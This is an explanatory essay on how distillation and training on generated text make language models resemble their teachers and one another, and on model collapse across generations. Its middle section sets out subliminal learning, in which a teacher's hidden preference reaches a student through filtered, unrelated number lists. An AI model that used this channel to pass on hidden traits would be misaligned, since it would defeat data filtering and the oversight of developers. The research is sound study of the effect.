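Suppose that a share *s* of a teacher's answers open with "Certainly!" and that the student opens this way with probability *q*. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for the opening averages

−[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives s/q = (1 − s)/(1 − q), so the loss is lowest when q = s. The same reasoning applies to every later token, given the text before it. For whole answers, the average loss is

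H(T) + KL(T‖S)

where H(T) is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change, and KL(T‖S) is the divergence of student S from teacher T. The divergence is zero only if both models give every answer with the same probability. An ideal student would therefore have all of its teacher's habits and show them equally often, including habits that no judge or voter rewards.

What a student model takes over from its teacher determines how often students match one another. Suppose teacher A opens 80% of its replies with a stock phrase and teacher B opens 10% with the same phrase. Two replies match on this trait if both use the phrase or neither does.

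| Students compared | Calculation | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Two students of A | 0.8² + 0.2² | 68% |
| Two students of B | 0.1² + 0.9² | 82% |
| One student of A and one of B | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 26% |
| Two students of an equal mix | 0.45² + 0.55² | 50.5% |

A student trained on a mix of A's and B's outputs is more varied than a student trained on A's or B's alone. But two students trained on the same mix have identical habits, so their replies match each other's just as often as each student's replies match its own. Each student would write like A in some replies and like B in others, rather than blend the two styles, because once a reply has opened in A's manner, A's way of continuing is the most probable.

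Mixing teachers leaves the variety of the whole market unchanged. If half of all companies copy A and half copy B, the answers of two companies' models picked at random match 50.5% of the time (a quarter of 68%, plus half of 26%, plus a quarter of 82%), the same as if every company used the mix. With the mix, each model's own answers vary more, but the models differ less from one another. People who always ask the same assistant would see more variety, while people who consult a second assistant for a different answer would gain less.

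Student models in experiments closely match their teacher when conditions are favourable. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained twenty students with identical starting parameters on the same answers from one teacher. The students' answers were very similar to the teacher's and differed little from one student to the next, although each student's answers varied slightly more than the teacher's.

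Competing companies usually start from different base models. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), training on a teacher's answers raised the embedding similarity between student and teacher from 0.788 to 0.862 for a Qwen student and from 0.814 to 0.874 for a Llama student. Most of the similarity existed before training, as expected when models answer the same requests, and training closed about a third of the remaining gap to a perfect match.

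A student model also picks up some habits more easily than others. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model on just under a thousand examples, including one metaphor for each of five topics, such as time and hope. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most often for that topic, that image then appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up food images, such as time as a sandwich, from one example. It needed five to seven copies to pick up an implausible image for time.

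Even seven copies are less than 1% of that training set. A phrase that opens most of a teacher's replies is far more common, so a student will probably learn it even if its base model rarely used it. An odd idea that the teacher produced only once is likely to disappear. Distillation should therefore pass on a teacher's common patterns more reliably than its rare answers.

### Style, knowledge and reasoning

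After ChatGPT's release, many developers fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined these reports by training their own imitations. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

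The team compared each imitation's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. They also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which shows how closely even a perfect copy would match.

| | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
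| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student model trained on the largest imitation set wrote answers that matched ChatGPT's in layout, length and tone almost as closely as a second ChatGPT answer did. The student had learned when to write a list as well as how often. On a separate test, Gudibande and colleagues found that it had also become less likely to produce toxic text.

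Broad imitation of ChatGPT's outputs did not pass on its factual knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters answered 17% of questions correctly before imitation and 10% afterwards, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Targeted imitation, in which the team trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, raised its score to 22%. The larger LLaMA model scored 20% at the start, 15% after broad imitation and 27% after targeted imitation. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that a modest amount of imitation adds little.

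Developers have since begun to distil reasoning by training a student model on the working that a teacher model writes out before its answer. This can greatly improve the student's ability. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested Olmo 3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 56% of the problems, and a version trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning from other models solved 92%. That version had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so the whole gain came from imitation.

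This result is compatible with the earlier conclusion about pretraining. Given sixteen attempts at each problem, the base model solved at least 94% of the problems, so imitation mainly made it more reliable at what it could already do. The scale of the training also differed, since Gudibande and colleagues' largest collection had fewer than 100,000 conversations and question-answer pairs.

Student models also copy the style of their teacher's reasoning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. On competition mathematics problems, the distilled model often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never used. These words may help the model reason, because they often come where a model abandons one approach and tries another. A student can therefore pick up a useful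 method along with a habit of wording, and a developer who wants the method may have to accept the wording.

However, training on a stronger model's outputs does not always produce a stronger model. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained student models on different teacher models' answers to the same requests. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the study's benchmark, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of the students. The best student scored 22.8 and was trained on answers from a teacher in the middle of the ranking. Students' reasoning was usually about as long as their teacher's, but Kimi-K3's student did not learn to reason as briefly as Kimi-K3.

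One possible reason is a mismatch between the teacher's text and what the student would have written. Of three teachers compared in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B reduced a small Qwen model's performance the most. Its word use was less similar to the student's (0.849) than a large Qwen model's was (0.899). But DeepSeek-R1's word use was just as dissimilar (0.846) and it did less harm, so word use cannot be the whole explanation. If developers get better results from teachers that already resemble their students, they will tend to choose such teachers, and distillation will then change each model less than it would if teachers were chosen at random.

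### Do students of one teacher resemble each other?

Researchers need a way to tell models apart before they can test whether models trained on the same model's outputs become alike. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five assistants of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written an answer. They used 10,000 answers from each assistant for training and another 1,000 from each for testing. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

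The team then altered the answers to find out what gave the models away, and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy with five assistants |
|---|---|
| The original answer | 97.1% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the markdown formatting | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

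A classifier can tell which model wrote most answers from word choice alone, including how often the model uses "the" and "and". It still succeeded after paraphrasing replaced much of the wording, so the exact words are not essential. A paraphrase keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, while a summary removes most of both.

The evidence suggests that models give much the same advice, but a classifier can still tell their outputs apart with high accuracy because it can rely on small, regular differences that a reader would not notice, such as a slightly lower rate of "the".

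Sun and colleagues used the classifier in two small experiments to separate the effect of the teacher from that of the base model. In the first, they fine-tuned a Llama base model and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, they fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The classifier told these two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

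These accuracies can be turned into distances. With equal numbers of answers from two models, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

½ (1 + d)

where *d*, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one model's range of answers into the other's. An accuracy of 59.8% implies a *d* of at least 0.20, and 98.9% implies at least 0.98. These are minimum values because a better classifier might find more differences. Students with different bases but a common teacher were therefore much harder to tell apart than students with a common base but different teachers.

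These experiments are good evidence that training on another model's text can make models from different developers write alike. But the two students of ChatGPT trained on the same dialogues, whereas companies that query the same teacher would normally ask it different questions. All the students were also small and had only one round of fine-tuning, while commercial assistants go through further stages that could add differences back. The experiments do not show how much closer the students' ideas became.

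Student models copy behaviour as well as prose. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Any agent that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that step isn't evidence of imitation. The team therefore treated a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it, and compared models on their optional tool calls, such as looking up a booking again before cancelling it. They combined this comparison with measures of how models order their steps, for example by checking the result after a change, and how they reuse information from earlier steps.

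Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work. They then compared the optional steps each model took, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the fine-tuning, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. When mandatory steps were included, similarity to both models rose by about the same amount (0.23 for Claude and 0.20 for R1), presumably because the fine-tuned model had become better at the tasks. With that measure alone, the researchers would have mistaken some of this improvement for imitation.

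Yang and colleagues also compared models already on the market with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest model from another company was a version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2, with a similarity of 82.7%, compared with 83.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 76.1% for GPT-5. Yang and colleagues interpret Kimi-K2's similarity as inheritance from Claude, but the comparison can't establish that, because two companies that both reward careful checking could independently train models with the same habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) and *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) propose other ways to detect undisclosed teacher models.

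A student's behavior can also be less varied than its teacher's. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a programming agent trained on records of Claude's work. The student used every type of action that its teacher used, but the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower, equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions. This kind of loss might occur because developers often train students only on a teacher's successful attempts.

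### Traits passed through unrelated text

In every example so far, the trait was visible in the training text. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also acquire a trait from text that has nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Their work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

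1. The researchers give a teacher a hidden instruction, for example to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the hidden instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar experiment with owls, in which the student even mentioned them in answers to everyday questions.

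Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having the same starting parameters. A simplified version of the argument is as follows. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change δ, which produced the love of cats. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on number lists respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs on those lists then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by an amount proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this movement and δ is

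δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

which can never be negative. Whatever the text is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or, at worst, not away from them, and the love of cats comes with those parameters. If the student started from different parameters, the same change δ would not have the same meaning for it, and the argument fails.

Later experiments partly support the requirement that teacher and student share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small open models that differ in known ways, such as their random starting parameters or the order of their pretraining text. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model with no planted preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the teacher's preferred animal, and the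 median gain in probability among those students. The Pythia models in the first four rows all trained on the same collection of text.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 |
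| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect was usually small. Part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%, presumably because the order of the numbers mattered more for them.

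When the student learned from the teacher's full table of probabilities instead of its text, preferences passed between models with different bases about as well as between models with the same base. One reason is that the table includes the teacher's probabilities for animal names even where none appears in the text. Removing the names from the training target greatly reduced the effect.

Subliminal learning is also fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional parameters and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions the student received. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% with the system prompt it had trained with and in 12.9% with no system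 prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Tang and colleagues dispute that the effect needs LoRA, because they produced it by training all 160 million parameters of a model. That model is far smaller than the ones Nief and colleagues used, however.

Hidden signals of this kind are thus unlikely to explain much of the similarity between assistants whose developers use their own base models and can't see one another's probability tables. They could matter more when many developers adapt the same open model, or when a company trains one version of a model on another's text. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which a model picked up a preference from ordinary prose written by a model of another family, even after researchers had filtered out explicit references to it. Prose can carry associations that numbers can't, so deleting every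 mention of a trait may not stop a student model from learning it.

### Two teachers compared with several

If a student matches its teacher's range of answers, training on few teachers should leave it with a narrow range. Karouzos and colleagues tested this with thirteen versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and all descended from one base model. They belong to three lines:

- The Think models trained on the reasoning of two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, followed by preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.
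- The Instruct models went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and contained no written-out reasoning.
- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every request sixteen times across fifteen tasks, from arithmetic to stories and contested moral questions. The team removed the Think models' reasoning and measured variety as the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

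| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Almost all of the Think line's loss of variety came in the first stage, while more than a third of the Instruct line's came during preference optimisation. Both ended at nearly the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when and how abruptly a model loses variety, but not how much remains at the end. They still advise developers who value variety to use more than two teachers, though their final figures give little support for this.

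Asking the Think models to answer without reasoning did not bring the variety back, so the loss came from what the models had learned rather than from reasoning before each answer. The loss also affected content more than wording. In story writing, wording was more varied in the final Think model than in the base model (0.80 compared with 0.23 on one measure), but the stories were more similar in content, with the embedding distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

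Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. A base model that gives five different answers to a sum is more varied than one that always gives the right answer, but its extra answers are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. Removing errors therefore explains most of the loss in programming, but less than half of it in the other tasks.

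Narrowing makes repeated attempts less useful, even where it improves single answers. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but the final Think model's by only 0.4, partly because that model was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the same method made every model less accurate because the models tended to give the misconception as their answer.

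The 93% result for reinforcement learning alone is less encouraging than it looks. The RL-Zero models may have kept their variety because the training changed them so little. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, about as many as the base model, and judges liked their stories no better than the base model's. By contrast, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

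The comparison between two teachers and several is seriously confounded because the Instruct line started its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety left, and the new examples raised this to 62%. The Instruct line therefore lost 38% relative to the base model but recovered variety relative to its actual starting point. That recovery might reflect the larger number of teachers, the removal of reasoning from the examples, or a second round of training on different text. To isolate the effect of the number of teachers, an experimenter would have to fine-tune copies of the same base model on equal amounts of similar text, using two teachers for one copy and many for another.

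The study also measures only how much each model repeats itself, not how similar different companies' models are. Two companies that distil the same two teachers would probably produce narrow models that give similar answers. If they distil different teachers, both models could become just as narrow but still differ from each other, as Sun and colleagues' two Qwen students differed in style.

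## Does repeated training on generated text narrow models further?

A student model that copies its teacher imperfectly may later become a teacher itself, and small losses in each generation could then add up.

### How sampling alone removes variety

A normal (Gaussian) distribution gives the simplest example. Draw *n* numbers from one, calculate their mean and variance, and treat the normal distribution with that mean and variance as a "model". Then draw *n* numbers from the model, fit a new model to them, and repeat. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so if we calculate the variance by dividing by *n*, it shrinks on average:

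E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/n) σ²ₜ

With *n* = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. A typical run keeps about 13%. The average is higher because a few runs end with unusually large variance.

Dividing by *n* − 1 removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but variety still disappears. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long series of such factors nearly always shrinks it, just as a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 in this case. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches a similar result and notes that the final model would produce only homogeneous data.

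The process can be very slow. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the number of generations before a Gaussian collapses grows roughly in proportion to *n*. They also study a model that learns only how often each word occurs. If a word appears λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving *k* generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ/k)

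A word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive 100 generations, but a word that appears ten times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance of surviving. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so chance alone would take a very long time to remove common words, though it could remove rare names and phrases much sooner. These results assume that each model fits its data almost perfectly, whereas real models add errors.

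Collapse makes a model's replies more alike, but it does not necessarily make two models more alike. Suppose that two companies' models each use a list in 20% of their replies, and that each model trains only on its own output. At first, any two replies match (both use a list or neither does) 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²), whether they come from one model or from both. Chance eventually leaves each model either always using a list, with probability 20%, or never using one. Two replies from the same model then always match, but because the models drift independently, replies from different models still match only 68% of the time on average across many such pairs of companies. If both models instead train on a common pool of their text, they drift together and their replies eventually always match. Whether collapse makes models more alike therefore depends on whether developers train on the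 same generated text.

### The early experiments

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data. To test for collapse in language models, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process.

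Perplexity, the measure of performance, is lower when a model gives the real text a higher probability. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, but it rose again over the generations that trained on generated text. A ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits that had tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

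The generated text came to include more passages to which the first model assigned high probability, and also more that the first model would never have generated. The models therefore lost variety and accumulated errors at the same time.

The procedure probably exaggerated the narrowing. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of picking one at random according to the model's probabilities. Each new training set was therefore narrower than the range of text the model could have written. Penalising repetition did not help, since it made the models produce worse continuations and roughly doubled their perplexity.

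Guo and colleagues studied variety directly in an experiment from the same period. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), they found that vocabulary, grammar and meaning all became less varied over successive generations of training on generated text.

### What changes when developers keep human text

In these experiments, generated text replaced all or most of the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested adding generated text to the existing data instead. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Error on held-back stories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones. The larger training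 sets explain only part of the difference, because models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

A simple mathematical model explains the result. Suppose that each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates new data from it. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only one part in *i* of the data at generation *i*. Its noise moves the fitted line by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total can never exceed

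1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first model. The table compares this limit with the two kinds of replacement.

| What each generation trains on | Error after 10 generations (first model = 1) | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| The newest generated data, always the same amount | 10 | 100 |
| The newest generated data, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| All data so far, including the original | at most 1.55 | at most 1.63 |

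A limit on average error does not guarantee that variety survives, because rare content contributes little to the average. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models to generate pictures of faces. With accumulated data, the pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories disappeared. The language experiment is also a limited test of human variety, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

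Theorists disagree about how much generated text is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with a limit on error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) notes that enough human data prevents collapse, but that a small, fixed share may not be sufficient. In the Gaussian example, if ten of every 100 numbers come fresh from the original distribution and the rest from the latest model, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. With one fresh number in every 100, it settles at about 66%.

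*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated text, but no large developer is known to train its main models that way. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) examined what developers had disclosed about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. Early versions reused their predecessors' sources and added new web text. Vu and colleagues conclude that the most realistic assumption is "accumulate and subsample", in which developers add new text to what they have and train on as much of the total as their computing budgets allow. This conclusion is reasonable, though companies have disclosed much less about their models since 2023. Under this assumption, complete collapse is unlikely, but the share of older human text may shrink as the collection grows.

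A gradual loss of variety is harder to rule out. In *Experimental evidence of progressive ChatGPT models self-convergence*, Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that newer versions of ChatGPT produce less varied text than older ones, even at a setting that allows considerable randomness. They suggest that generated text in the training data may be responsible. Changes in post-training could have the same effect, and comparing finished versions cannot separate the two causes.

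### Several models that train on each other's text

Most research on collapse studies a single model trained on its own output, but web pages contain text from many companies' models. Vu and colleagues represent this with several developers who each have private human data and share a public human dataset. At every update, each developer reuses some of its human data and adds text from a common pool that includes output from all the latest models.

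A simplified version of their equations shows what happens to the models' habits. Let x₁ and x₂ be how often two models would use lists if each learned only from its own developer's human data. At each update, generated text makes up a share *a* of the training data, and the rest is the developer's human data. The new habit of model *k* is then

hₖ = (1 − a) xₖ + a h̄

where h̄ is the average habit of the two previous models. This average stays at the midpoint of x₁ and x₂, so the gap between the models is

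h₁ − h₂ = (1 − a)(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose human data alone would lead one model to use lists in 80% of replies and the other in 20%. If half of the training text is generated, the models settle at 65% and 35%. The gap between them halves at the first update and then stays the same. It disappears only if all the text is generated.

Human text can therefore protect models from collapse without keeping them different. The gap between two models depends on x₁ − x₂, which is zero if the developers' human data would lead both models to the same habit. For example, two companies that keep the same old copy of the web in their training data would avoid degenerate output, but that data would not make their models differ.

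For their main experiment, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one base model. One copy learned from science questions and the other from school mathematics problems, and both also learned from a common collection of books. The copies then went through 15 rounds of further fine-tuning, with no generated text, with half generated text or with only generated text. The team measured the embedding similarity between the two models' completions. These are the results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

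| What the models had to complete | At the start | After 15 rounds, human text only | After 15 rounds, half generated | After 15 rounds, all generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Passages from books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The exchange also made the models more capable. When half of the text was generated, the mathematics model's loss on science questions fell from 3.7 to 3.0, and the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4. Each model's loss on its own subject rose by only 0.1. With human text alone, each model got worse at the other's subject. With generated text alone, each still improved at it, but the mathematics model's loss on its own problems rose from 1.2 to 1.9. Larger Llama models, older OPT models and groups of three models showed much the same pattern.

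Some of the added similarity is the result of learning. Two models that can both answer a science question will give more similar answers than if only one of them can. The passages from books are a better test, because both models had trained on books from the start. On those passages, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.59 without any generated text. That was most of the increase, so the human text they shared was probably the main cause. Training on half generated text raised similarity a little further, to 0.64, but training on purely generated text did not.

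The experiment may also overstate how much competitors learn from one another. Both models came from the same base, and each wrote its contributions in response to questions from the private datasets, so the pool contained the questions that the other model had not seen. On the real web, a company's private data would reach its competitors only when users' requests happened to elicit it.

Models can also converge without further training if they read one another's text. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral write about Bitcoin's prospects. The models shared a collection of posts that started with 20 written by humans. In each round, each model read a random half of the collection and added a one-sentence post. At first the three wrote about different things, such as interest rates, companies adopting cryptocurrency, and regulation.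 After 60 rounds, when models had written 90% of the posts, all three predicted mainstream adoption driven by institutions and a growing user base, tempered by volatility and security concerns.

The models in that experiment were built on different base models, so their convergence is more striking than the convergence in Vu and colleagues' work. But the effect may not last, because a model that no longer reads the posts can return to its earlier answers. It could still matter in practice, since many assistants search the web before they reply.

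### When people choose which outputs to keep

The analyses so far assume that generated texts enter the next training set at random. In practice, people post the answers they like and discard the rest, and developers filter what they collect. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A model produces several candidates, a person picks one with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the next model trains on the picks.

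Let pₜ(y) be the probability that the model of round *t* gives answer *y*, and let r(y) be how much people like it. If the person chooses from a very large number of candidates, and the next model learns the picks perfectly, then

pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · exp(r(y)) / E[exp(r)]

The denominator is the same for every answer, so each round multiplies the odds of one style against another by the exponential of the difference in reward. After *t* rounds, the odds are

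pₜ(a) / pₜ(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp(t [r(a) − r(b)])

A reward gap of 0.2 means that people choose style *a* over style *b* about 55% of the time. If the model starts with an even split, ten rounds multiply the odds by e², or about 7.4, and style *a* then appears in 88% of answers. Ferbach and colleagues point out that the resulting distribution has the same form as the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Ten rounds of picking are equivalent to training with a β of 0.1, though no developer has built a reward model.

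Selection is slower when people see only a few candidates, because those few are sometimes all in the same style. The outcome also depends on how much human text each generation keeps. The table shows both effects for a gap of 0.2 and an even initial split, assuming the human text also uses the two styles equally often.

| Candidates per choice | Human text in each round | Share of the preferred style |
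|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 73% after ten rounds |
| 4 | none | 82% after ten rounds |
| very many | none | 88% after ten rounds |
| very many | a tenth | levels off at about 79% |
| very many | half | levels off at about 55% |

Without human text, the preferred style becomes more common each round until the other has practically disappeared. If human text is included, the preferred style still becomes more common at first, but then stops because the human text brings back some of the less popular style every round.

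Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates small pictures in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, they produced 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500. When they favoured pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, the model came to produce little else. In another test, they favoured pictures that the classifier could confidently place in a category, whichever category it was. Some categories still became much more common than others, because the classifier recognised them more easily. Selecting by a score can therefore reduce variety in a trait that the score was not meant to measure. When the team mixed in real pictures, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the pictures still became easier to classify.

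*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds a similar drift towards the preferred category and shows that a limited amount of real data is not enough when someone deliberately manipulates the selection. Both papers tested images, so the size of the effect in text is unknown.

Unlike chance, selection can make models more alike even if they never train on each other's outputs, because each model moves towards the style people prefer. As with preference training, the models can still differ in habits that nobody selects for.

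### Can generated text improve a model and narrow it?

Developers use generated text because it often improves their models. In pretraining, they most often have a model rephrase existing web pages, for example as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, and the model supplies most of the wording. They also have models write new "textbooks" from a list of topics, in which case the model supplies much of the content as well.

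Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared these methods by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters and measuring their loss on varied English text. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30% in most cases.

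Textbook-style data were less useful than rephrased text. Training on textbooks alone, or on a mixture that was two-thirds textbooks, gave clearly worse results than training on web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks beat web text only after about 20 billion tokens. This may be because rephrasing keeps the ideas of millions of human authors, while generated textbooks draw on what one model has learned.

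Kang and colleagues see their results as mixed evidence on collapse. Some theories predict that even a small share of synthetic data causes damage. Rephrased text did not cause it, but the textbook results partly matched those predictions. The study covered only one round of training, so it would not have shown small losses that build up over generations.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, tested larger models and used benchmark scores instead of loss. The models had 8 billion parameters and were trained on 180 billion tokens. Every mixture except the baseline was 60% web text and 40% synthetic text.

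| Synthetic part of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (web text only) | 56.6 |
| Web pages rephrased as questions and answers | 58.4 |
| Cosmopedia (generated textbooks, blog posts and stories) | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-CC's synthetic text (pages rephrased in several formats) | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb (the company's own varied rephrasing) | 63.7 |

The benefit of synthetic text lasted longer when the text was more varied. Text in a single format helped early in training, but the gain levelled off, while the advantage of the more varied BeyondWeb text kept growing. The comparison somewhat favours BeyondWeb, because its researchers rephrased carefully selected pages, whereas the question-and-answer version used ordinary web pages.

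Part of the benefit of rephrasing may come from choosing and cleaning good pages, since both studies used largely unfiltered web text as their baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested rephrasing on high-quality pages from Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's large web dataset. The researchers continued training a partly trained model on 10 billion tokens of the original pages, question-and-answer versions of them, or a mixture. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439 respectively, up from 0.373 beforehand. When the human text was already good, rephrasing it added almost nothing, although it might help more in longer training runs, where developers would otherwise have to repeat the same pages.

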